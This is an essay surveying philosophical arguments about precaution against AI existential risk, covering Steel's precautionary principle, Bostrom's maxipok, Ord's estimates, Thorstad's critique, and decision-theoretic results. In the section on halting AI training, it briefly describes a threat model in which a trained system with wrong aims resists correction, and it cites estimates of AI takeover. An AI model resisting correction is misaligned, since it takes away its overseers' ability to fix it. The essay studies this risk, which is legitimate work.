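# Philosophical Arguments For and Against Precaution on AI Existential Risk

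## What is the precautionary principle, and how does Daniel Steel defend it?

The precautionary principle is a family of principles according to which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against a serious threat. Since the 1980s, negotiators have written versions of it into international agreements on chlorofluorocarbons, biodiversity and climate change. Some people who study artificial intelligence fear that very capable systems could kill everyone or otherwise end humanity's prospects. Others think this is far-fetched, and no one has a well-tested method for measuring the chance. Philosophers now argue over whether precautionary reasoning applies here, so that even a small or unknown chance of such an outcome is reason enough to restrict AI, given that restrictions also have drawbacks.

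An *existential risk* is a risk of *existential catastrophe*, which is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The *expected utility* of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and standard decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. *Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, and it can be very cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, a cautious option yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while a bolder option yields 15 and 5. Maximin favors the cautious option, because 6 is better than 5. But if the first scenario has a probability of 0.99, the expected utility is 6.99 for the cautious option and 14.9 for the bolder one, so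 following maximin means giving up a lot of expected utility for a slightly better worst outcome.

Taking AI risk seriously does not require anything as strict as maximin. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) proposes that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He complains that even well-qualified commentators on AI forget this. His rule helps to decide which dangers deserve attention, but it does not settle what to do about them or how much to give up in doing it. The precautionary principle becomes controversial when it addresses those questions.

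### The dilemma objection

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is among the most familiar formulations of the precautionary principle. It applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The Wingspread statement of 1998, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

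In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) accepts the Rio wording, noting that people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. He objects to a strong reading, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He argues that precautions carry risks too. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on nuclear power pushes a country toward coal. The expense of a precaution may itself cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy.

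In Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water, keeping the limit at 50 parts per billion might, in the worst case, kill more than 100 people a year. Lowering it to 10 would cost over $200 million a year. Some researchers estimate that every $7 million of regulatory spending leads to one death, and by this disputed estimate the stricter limit might kill as many as 30 people a year. A regulator who must avoid every possible risk of death is therefore not allowed to lower the limit or to keep it.

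Critics argue that weak versions of the precautionary principle are true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions are incoherent, since they often forbid the steps they recommend. Daniel Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015).

### Steel's reply

Steel is a philosopher of science. According to the UBC Department of Philosophy, his research deals especially with environmental and public health issues. His reply to the dilemma combines three elements.

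Steel begins with the *meta-precautionary principle*, which stays close to the Rio wording: uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious environmental threats. It excludes decision rules that produce paralysis when the science is uncertain, but it does not determine whether an official should allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic. Steel uses this restriction to answer the charge that the principle is trivial. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities. An agency that will act only after showing that expected benefits exceed expected costs cannot act when those probabilities are missing, so the principle counts against relying on that method alone. Not everyone already follows the principle, either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, whose dangers regulators disregarded because they lacked proof that it caused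 lung disease.

Steel also uses history to justify adopting the meta-principle. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, summarizes the argument: environmental policy offers many cases of long and costly delay, while rushes into seriously harmful regulation are relatively rare, so a correction is needed. Boyer objects that this record supports precaution only in health and environmental policy, against catastrophes with a plausible mechanism, whereas Steel applies his principle much more widely, even to pre-emptive war and riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Applying the argument to AI would stretch it further, since AI's regulatory history is short. Anyone who did so would need some reason to think that AI regulators also tend to err on the side of delay.

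The second element is the *tripod*, which turns the general idea into a usable rule. It has a harm condition (how bad the possible effect must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be) and a recommended precaution. Specifying all three gives a "version" of the principle. A very demanding version would ban an activity if it might lead to irreversible harm. A milder one would call for a substitute, where feasible, only if there were some scientific evidence of irreversible harm. Boyer quotes a version that Steel favors, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to a catastrophe.

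The last element is *proportionality*, which Steel divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Steel illustrates consistency with climate policy. He counts the possible effects of climate change as catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely. On the estimates he uses, an effective carbon tax would reduce the world's gross product by 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, and he sees little basis for calling that a catastrophe. The version that recommends the tax therefore does not also recommend against it. Steel contrasts this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend a preventive attack, the principle cannot justify one.

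To choose a version of the principle for a particular case, Steel first sets a safety target and defines the harm condition as a failure to meet it. He then picks the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice. Unlike a popular fix for the strong principle, his account lets the evidence required vary from case to case.

That repair is a fixed minimum of evidence, or *de minimis* condition, which a threat must meet before the principle applies. Some such threshold seems sensible, and Hopster, writing on climate uncertainty, finds general agreement that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm. A threshold rules out far-fetched fears, but Steel points out that it doesn't help when there are harms on both sides that meet it. Reactor accidents and the climate effects of burning coal are both realistic, so the principle would still recommend against nuclear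 power and also against banning it. The consistency test compares the two sets of harms directly. If both meet the same conditions, that version of the principle cannot justify the ban, and its supporters must find a better-supported case or a different precaution.

Steel also rejects attempts to ignore the harms of a precaution. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests that giving surgical patients antibiotics is a precaution only with respect to infection, so the spread of resistant bacteria is not relevant. Steel replies that nothing justifies leaving out a plausible and significant harm. Other defenders argue that a duty not to cause harm outweighs a duty to do good. Steel argues that this does not help a regulator, because enacting a regulation is itself an act, and the duty not to cause harm covers its bad effects as well.

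### Gardiner's restricted maximin

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, tries to avoid incoherence by a different route. He keeps maximin but confines it to special circumstances, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions:

- Reliable probabilities for the outcomes are unavailable.
- The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
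- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Steel restates the conditions more strictly: nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe, its downsides are very small, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. He objects that such a decision is easy and that many rules would give the same answer. One of them is minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest. Suppose that carrying on as usual yields 100 if all goes well and −1,000 if it does not, and that a precaution removes the danger but lowers the payoff by a fixed amount.

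| Cost of precaution | Result with precaution | Result without it | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected utility at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 or −1,000 | Take it | Take it | Take it |
| 600 | −500 | 100 or −1,000 | Take it | Do without | Do without |

When the precaution is nearly free, all three rules agree, so the case gives no reason to prefer maximin. When it costs 600, the rules disagree, and Gardiner's easy case doesn't show which one to follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument from Greg Bognar that expected utility, with equal probabilities wherever the real ones are unknown, matches Gardiner's rule in every case the rule covers. Defenders of precaution answer that treating unknown probabilities as equal creates an illusion of control. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even Gardiner's claim that his principle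 fits our intuitions about the central cases.

In *Ethics and climate change*, Gardiner (2010) answers the charge of triviality, which Sunstein has also pressed against him, by arguing that people can care little about the gains they give up even when the precaution is expensive. Suppose the world could rule out catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by accumulating luxury goods two years more slowly. The loss in dollars would be enormous, but people might still care little about it compared with those benefits.

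This is a fair reply to Steel's "minimal cost" wording, which is stricter than Gardiner's own condition. It is weaker where the precaution threatens something people care about a great deal. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, contend that even climate policy is such a case. The measures against warming bring considerable costs and perhaps catastrophic risks of their own, so a principle suited to cheap and safe precautions cannot replace weighing risks against each other. One of the main disputes about AI is how much people would lose by going without more capable systems, so Gardiner's second condition cannot be taken for granted.

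### An illustration: halting the training of more capable AI

Steel's case studies concern climate change, a growth hormone for cattle and the regulation of chemicals. Others have applied the precautionary principle to AI, as in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). The application below is an illustration and is not Steel's.

Suppose the harm condition is an existential catastrophe, the knowledge condition is mere possibility, and the recommended precaution is a worldwide halt on training AI systems more capable than today's. This version of the principle recommends the halt, since AI could possibly cause such a catastrophe. But the halt could possibly lead to one too. It might hold back a technology that humanity would later need to survive another threat, such as an engineered pandemic, or leave the field to developers who ignore the halt and take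 less care. Even if these outcomes are improbable, the halt fails the consistency test because the knowledge condition requires only that they be possible.

The natural remedy is to ask for more evidence, and Steel's favored condition, a scientifically plausible mechanism, is a good candidate. The usual mechanism proposed for AI is that training rewards a system for good results without giving its developers full control over the aims it acquires, and a capable enough system with the wrong aims might resist correction. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that the line between misuse and "autonomous misaligned actions" would blur as AI acts more independently. William Leiss and Richard Smith quote the passage on the web page announcing their book *Treacherous Tech*, which is due in spring 2027. By contrast, an essay in Noema calls extinction by rogue AI extremely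 unlikely and argues that the scenario rests on dubious assumptions and ignores physical limits on what an AI could do.

Only part of that criticism bears on the knowledge condition. A mechanism can be scientifically plausible and still very unlikely to operate, so low probability alone does not make it fail the condition. Dubious assumptions and physical limits would, if the critics are right about them. The same standard applies to the halt. Its supporters have to show that the route from AI to catastrophe has better scientific support than the route from the halt to catastrophe. If it does, some knowledge condition admits the first route and excludes the second, and the halt passes. If the two routes are about equally speculative, a condition strict enough to exclude one will exclude both.

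The harm condition matters just as much. Slower medical progress and lost income are not existential catastrophes, so under the version above they cannot make the halt inconsistent, however large they are. If the condition were instead severe harm to many millions of people, which is roughly Steel's ground for calling climate change catastrophic, delayed medicines might well qualify, and the halt could again be inconsistent.

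Even if the halt passes, efficiency requires comparing it with less drastic measures. For example, a government could require outside safety tests before and during each large training run and let a regulator stop any run that fails them. This would sacrifice far fewer of AI's benefits than a general halt. Under Steel's scheme, the tests are preferable to the halt if they are good enough to meet the safety target. They do not meet it if a dangerous system could pass them, however many benefits they preserve. In practice, nobody may know how good the tests are. Under the meta-principle, officials could not use that uncertainty as grounds for postponing both measures, but the principle would not determine which to choose.

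### Objections to Steel's scheme

Neil Manson, who reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks Steel's approach is biased too far against new technology. Steel wants precaution to govern science as well as policy, so that the evidence needed to accept that a technology is safe depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. In Manson's example of a genetically modified crop, the same possible harm counts two or three times. Scientists who work to precautionary standards are more likely to report that the crop may be harmful. Governments, following the meta-principle, direct regulators to use a precautionary rule. The regulators then choose a version of that rule made for such crops and apply it to the scientists' report.

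Steel's account offers some protection against this because he holds that ethical values must never override the pursuit of truth in science, and because the consistency test applies the same version of the principle to both the technology and the precaution. But if researchers accept weaker evidence for the harms of a technology than for the harms of restricting it, a precaution could pass the test because of that difference alone. This could happen with AI, where an evaluator might report an ambiguous test result as a warning sign and a regulator might then set a low threshold for acting on warning signs. Using a cautious standard at one stage and a neutral one at the other would avoid the problem.

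Manson also objects that Steel leaves the main terms of his harm conditions unclear. Agreeing that climate change could be catastrophic and that a carbon tax would not be does not settle what counts as a catastrophe, or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. Manson also finds that Steel uses "irreversible" to mean damage from which recovery takes a long time, and asks how long is too long. These terms matter to the consistency test because whether a precaution passes depends on whether its own costs count as catastrophic.

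Steel does not seem to have published a reply to Manson, but he has since worked on the related concept of societal collapse. *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, by Steel, Belotti and colleagues, defines it as a reduction of collective capacity that brings a pervasive and difficult-to-reverse loss of basic functionality. This is more exact than "catastrophe", but "difficult to reverse" does not answer Manson's question about time. In the AI debate, extinction is a clear and irreversible case, but a "drastic" loss of humanity's potential is open to much the same complaint that Manson makes about Steel's terms.

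The worked example also supports a criticism by Christian Munthe, who has written his own book on the ethics of precaution. Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, observes that consistency and efficiency are tests of precautions, not of versions of the principle. A version that recommended against every option would be useless in practice, but the consistency test would not show it to be wrong. Many different harm and knowledge conditions can yield proportionate precautions, which vary greatly in what they sacrifice. Steel later developed a mathematical form of the principle with Paul Bartha in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), but Munthe's objection is ethical. To choose between a version that counts only existential catastrophes and one that also counts millions of delayed cures, a decision maker must judge how much worse the catastrophes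 would be, and Steel deliberately leaves such judgments out of his theory.

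## Why do Bostrom and Ord put preventing existential catastrophe first?

Steel's account leaves open how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than an ordinary disaster. Nick Bostrom (2013) estimates the difference in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He assumes that most lives have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally no matter when it is lived or whether the person already exists. This is an *impersonal view*, meaning that it also counts people who might never exist.

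Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second would end human history, most of which may still lie ahead.

Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the loss from an existential catastrophe ignores space travel and minds that run on computers. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each person lives for about 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, therefore saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, which is 100 million. If future minds do run on computers, he estimates that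 there could be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, and far smaller reductions in risk would then outweigh saving a billion people for certain. He acknowledges in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value in this way.

### Maxipok and its limits

From this Bostrom derives *maxipok*, a rule for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", any outcome without existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends, and intends it mainly as a guide to where limited altruistic effort will do the most good. It is therefore less strict than the lexical utility rule, a formal principle discussed in the next section.

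Maxipok also differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome. No option reduces existential risk to zero. For all anyone knows, a change in the physical vacuum that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago is about to destroy the Earth. Extinction is therefore the worst possible outcome of every option, so maximin favors whichever option would be best if extinction were about to happen. Bostrom says this implies that everyone ought to start partying, which he finds implausible. Maxipok doesn't have this implication, because it depends on how likely a catastrophe is under each option.

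The comparison requires probabilities, or at least a judgment about which option is safer, and Steel designed his principle for cases where probabilities are missing. Bostrom answers that the relevant probability is the degree of belief a reasonable observer would have on the present evidence. Even an empty cave is unsafe in this sense if you can't tell whether a lion lives there. This makes maxipok usable when the science is poor, but two careful people may then reach very different estimates.

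The rule can also weigh against stopping a dangerous technology, because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He expects a mature civilization to be able to build superintelligent machines, so a worldwide ban on advanced AI that nobody could ever lift might be an existential catastrophe by his definition. A temporary halt would not be. A later section covers his 2003 and 2026 papers, which discuss timing.

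Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. It could save fuel by hovering, but it would crash when the fuel ran out, so it would do better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. The analogy supports getting through the dangerous period, though not necessarily by the quickest route. Bostrom thinks that some technologies might doom a civilization that acquires them before it has enough insight and coordination. He also warns that the surveillance needed to keep anyone from obtaining such technologies could lead to permanent repression. He admits that there is no known solution to the problem of how to minimize existential risk. Two people who accept maxipok can therefore disagree about whether to halt AI, if one is more afraid of misaligned systems and the other of the regime that would enforce the halt.

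### Ord's case in *The Precipice*

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) relies less on counting future lives. People usually make a technology safe by trial and error, finding and fixing the cause after something goes wrong. Humanity would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe, so Ord argues that it needs foresight instead, along with institutions that never fail. He thinks that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom, and that humanity has relied partly on luck so far.

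One of his examples is the Soviet submarine B-59, which an American warship was trying to force to the surface during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The captain, who had no radio contact and thought war might have begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard, so his consent was also needed, and he refused.

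An AI system might still cause serious but limited harm before any system could cause an existential catastrophe, and governments could learn from that warning. Ord's later comments on Covid suggest that they might not learn much. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he calls the pandemic a warning shot but finds that spending on defenses against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and even worse in the United States.

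Ord gives several moral reasons to worry about existential catastrophe. It could kill everyone alive and prevent trillions of future lives, and future people cannot defend themselves against risks that the present generation imposes on them. It would also squander what roughly 100 billion earlier people built. Ord adds that a civilization, like a person, can be reckless, and that the loss would be even greater if the universe has no other intelligent life.

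Not all of these reasons depend on the impersonal view. Someone who gives no weight to merely possible people can still care about billions of deaths or about what we owe earlier generations. Bostrom makes a similar point, citing the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. But without counting the enormous number of future lives, these reasons do not clearly give preventing existential catastrophe priority over everything else. They make it a very important aim that people would have to weigh against others, such as curing diseases sooner.

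This approach depends more on the probabilities, and Ord's are high. In 2020 he put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He put the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These were rough personal judgments, which he said could easily be three times too high or too low. He also described the case for AI risk as the most speculative case for a major risk in the book.

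In the 2024 talk, Ord said that none of his risk estimates had moved very far. He thought that the race between large companies had raised the risk from AI, that growing government interest had lowered it, and that the move from game-playing systems to language models had mixed effects. In the podcast episode *#131 Toby Ord* (November 2025), he considered the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now" and AI the greatest current risk, though he noted that some able researchers still think the danger is overblown.

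Ord's proposals have become stricter. *The Precipice* favors developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but does not recommend giving up the dangerous ones for good. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord called for a moratorium on superintelligence until society found a compelling case for lifting it. His median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, though he was very uncertain. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), which accompanies the interview, lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual as a common error. This criticism is close to Steel's meta-precautionary principle.

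### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Under Price's rule, the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. So even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is far below 1 in 10, as a skeptic may think, it may still be too high to ignore. Price takes a rough standard for how low it would have to be from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or around one for every 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

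If AI had a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 800. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, it would be 800 million, if the catastrophe were extinction. So Price's threshold is strict but not absurd, even for someone who counts only people now alive. The comparison with aviation is loose, because analysts can calculate accident rates from millions of flights but have no comparable data on AI catastrophes.

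Price concludes that those who want to dismiss the risk bear the burden of proof. Criminal courts also divide the burden unevenly, because convicting an innocent person is an especially bad mistake. Price cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the rate at about 1 in 100.

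Very low estimates are hard to rely on because they may contain such errors. Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a tiny probability, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a study puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study is badly flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the study's figure and ten times Price's limit. The same arithmetic applies to catastrophes that restrictions on AI might cause, so it is a reason to investigate both dangers but does not by itself favor a restriction.

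### Thorstad's objection: the future may be short

Bostrom's calculation assumes that humanity will have a very long future if it avoids catastrophe now. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, David Thorstad (2022) extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the belief that existential risk is high.

Suppose that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Multiplying each of these chances by *v* and adding the results gives the expected value of the future, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*.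 Surviving it has an expected value of *v*/*r*, including the value of this century and all later ones. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The gain does not depend on the risk *r*. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also means that humanity will probably not last long enough to benefit much. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only *v*, the value of a single century.

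This greatly reduces Bostrom's figure. A billion people with 100-year lives make a billion lives per century. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, surviving this one is worth about five centuries, or five billion lives. Reducing this century's risk by one in 100 million then saves about 50 lives in expectation instead of 100 million. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) faults such calculations for confusing the total risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in a single period, ignoring the other risks that remain, and neglecting how populations change over time.

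Preventing extinction still matters under this objection. With eight billion people, reducing this century's risk by a hundredth of its present level would be worth about 80 million lives. That would justify expensive precautions, but it would no longer automatically outweigh every other good.

The usual reply is that risk will not stay constant. Ord borrows the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils" for a dangerous period that a civilization may pass through safely. If risk is high now but later becomes very low, surviving this century is worth far more. The following figures are illustrations calculated with the same model.

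| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Gain from reducing this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.1*v* |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1*v* |
| 20% | 0.01% | 200*v* |
| 1% | 0.01% | 10*v* |

When later risk is low, a high present risk does strengthen the case for prevention. Bostrom gives several reasons to expect risk to fall that far: no disaster on one planet could destroy a civilization spread across many, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee and prevent threats. Thorstad thinks the arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak. Settling other planets, for instance, would probably not protect anyone from a misaligned AI.

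If he is right, the case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority depends partly on advanced AI arriving and making the world safer. That would be a reason to develop it carefully rather than never develop it. Ord offers another route, which he calls existential security, in which norms, treaties and institutions bring risk down and keep it low. He expects this to take decades, and no one knows whether such institutions could keep risk low for thousands of years.

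Thorstad's critics answer that the case for putting existential risk first needs only a reasonable chance of a lasting fall in risk. According to *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, his conclusion requires near certainty that humanity will never get the risk close to zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. This reply is strong because even a 1 percent chance of the fall in the table's third row contributes 2*v*, twenty times the gain under constant risk. But the fall has to be large. A 1 percent chance of risk falling only to 1 percent per century would contribute just 0.02*v*.

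### MacAskill and Assadi's objection: survival is not everything

Maxipok treats all outcomes without existential catastrophe as equally acceptable. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that this makes sense only if almost all possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless, whatever people do now. They call this assumption Dichotomy. If it is false, people may be able to improve the long-term future without reducing the risk of existential catastrophe.

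They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript *x* marks the action, and *b* marks a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money instead. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the gain from the action is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

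The part before the plus sign is the *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is the *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future will be if there is no catastrophe.

In their main example, advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to 0, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times. If survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value of the future is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it. The existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, so the government makes things worse overall, but under maxipok it would still be the right choice because it lowers the risk of extinction.

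The result depends on the numbers. If the risk of extinction were 10 percent, the government would raise the expected value from 90 to 95. If AI posed Ord's 1 in 10 risk and no other risk mattered, a restriction that removed all of it would be worthwhile even if it permanently reduced the value of the future by 9 percent. The objection is strongest when the risk is small or the precaution removes only a little of it.

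Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value. He defends the concept by arguing that civilizations above a certain standard might gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care.

Another defense is that value has an upper limit, so any flourishing society would already be close to the best. They answer that suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously. The best use of resources may also be thousands of times better than any other likely use, making almost every other future nearly worthless by comparison. They are undecided about this, but point out that groups with different values may divide the available resources. The value of the future would then depend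 on how much the groups with the best values controlled, and could fall anywhere between the extremes.

Maxipok might still be correct if only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, but MacAskill and Assadi think that AI makes this condition unlikely to hold. An AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check that its goals had not changed, so a political arrangement might last indefinitely. They consider such a permanent lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. This claim is speculative, and the world-government example depends on a similar one, because if the 5 percent loss faded after a thousand years, it would be trivial beside a 1 percent risk of losing millions of years.

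Rejecting maxipok leaves open whether to slow AI down. MacAskill and Assadi themselves suggest international agreements on AI or limits on computing power, to give people more time to deliberate before making irreversible decisions. They also want to prevent any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI. On their view, a restriction that lowered the risk of catastrophe could still be a mistake if it permanently concentrated power in the hands of whoever enforced it.

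## Does decision theory favor precaution against catastrophe?

Someone who wanted a firmer commitment than maxipok could try to turn precaution into an exact decision rule that compares any two options by how likely each is to end in catastrophe. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that such rules conflict with other plausible requirements of rational choice.

### Peterson's impossibility results

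Under one rule Peterson considers, the option less likely to end in catastrophe is better, and neither is better if the two are equally likely to do so. If a government must choose between two AI policies, each with a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, the rule implies that neither policy is better.

| | Extinction | Great benefit | Small benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10% | 60% | 30% |
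| Policy B | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Policy A seems clearly better, and an axiom called covariance implies that it is. According to this axiom, an option improves when a better outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a worse one and nothing else changes. But the rule favors neither policy, because the chance of extinction is the same under both, so the rule is inconsistent with the axiom.

Peterson's proof assumes that a decision maker can rank all options from best to worst. Defenders of precaution replied that their principle is meant for harder cases, in which nobody can compare some of the probabilities or the values at stake are *incommensurable*, meaning that they share no common scale. Stewart (2024) proves in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the conflict remains in these cases. Stewart's version refers only to which options are acceptable in a given choice. Two options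 may both be acceptable because they are equally good or because nobody can compare them. The rule then implies that both policies are acceptable, while covariance implies that only A is.

Stewart acknowledges that a defender of precaution can avoid the problem by dropping the second part of the rule and letting other considerations decide when the risks of catastrophe are equal. Peterson's other main result therefore concerns a weaker rule without that part. This rule excludes an option only if the option is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in an equally bad catastrophe and neither catastrophe has a negligible probability.

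This rule conflicts with Peterson's requirement that if an option becomes less likely to produce the better ordinary outcomes, some reduction in its chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for the loss. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates this with an option that has a 25 percent chance each of yielding +10, +5, −5 and −10. If 10 percentage points of probability move from +10 to +5, moving another 10 points from −10 to −5 makes up for the loss.

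Boyer-Kassem objects that defenders of precaution have no reason to accept this requirement, since their central claim is that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for a catastrophe. Steel objects that any account of exactly what would make up for what would be arbitrary. Stewart's version avoids the problem of exactness by requiring only one case in which an option remains acceptable even though it is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. The weaker rule directly contradicts this requirement because it implies that no such case exists.

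That makes the theorem hard to dispute but also limits what it proves. Precaution is not incoherent in itself, but anyone who adopts the rule has to refuse every trade-off of this kind. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, similarly finds that precaution is hard to combine with any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's framework needs a list of possible outcomes. Precaution may matter most when that list is incomplete, as it was before anyone knew that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer. The objection is reasonable for new chemicals, but it is a weaker defense of precaution about AI, because extinction is already on the list.

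Stewart suggests reconciling trade-offs and precaution by applying them one after the other. The decision maker first considers every probability estimate that the evidence does not rule out, and keeps only the options that have the highest expected utility on at least one of them. From these, the decision maker chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across all the estimates is highest.

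Suppose that developing a powerful AI system is worth 100 if it goes well and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, and that not developing it is worth 0. If estimates of the risk run from 1 to 20 percent, the expected utility of development ranges from 89 down to −120. Both options pass the first step, and the second step favors not developing the system, because 0 is better than −120. If the estimates run only from 1 to 5 percent, development is worth at least 45, so it is always the better option. The second step starts to favor not developing the system when the highest estimate passes about 9 percent. In this example, Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 would be just high enough to rule out development, if the evidence does not exclude it. People who disagree about AI would then have to argue about which estimates to admit.

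### The lexical utility rule

Steel's coauthor Paul Bartha prefers the opposite order, with catastrophe first and trade-offs second. He and C. Tyler DesRoches proposed the lexical utility rule in 2021, and Steel and Bartha's *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* extended it to choices among several catastrophic risks. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

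Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the rule with two utility functions. The first, *u*₁, is −1 if an outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The second, *u*₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. Let EU₁ and EU₂ be the expected values of these functions. EU₁ is then just the probability of catastrophe with a minus sign in front. A decision maker should choose option B over option A if

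EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or if EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A).

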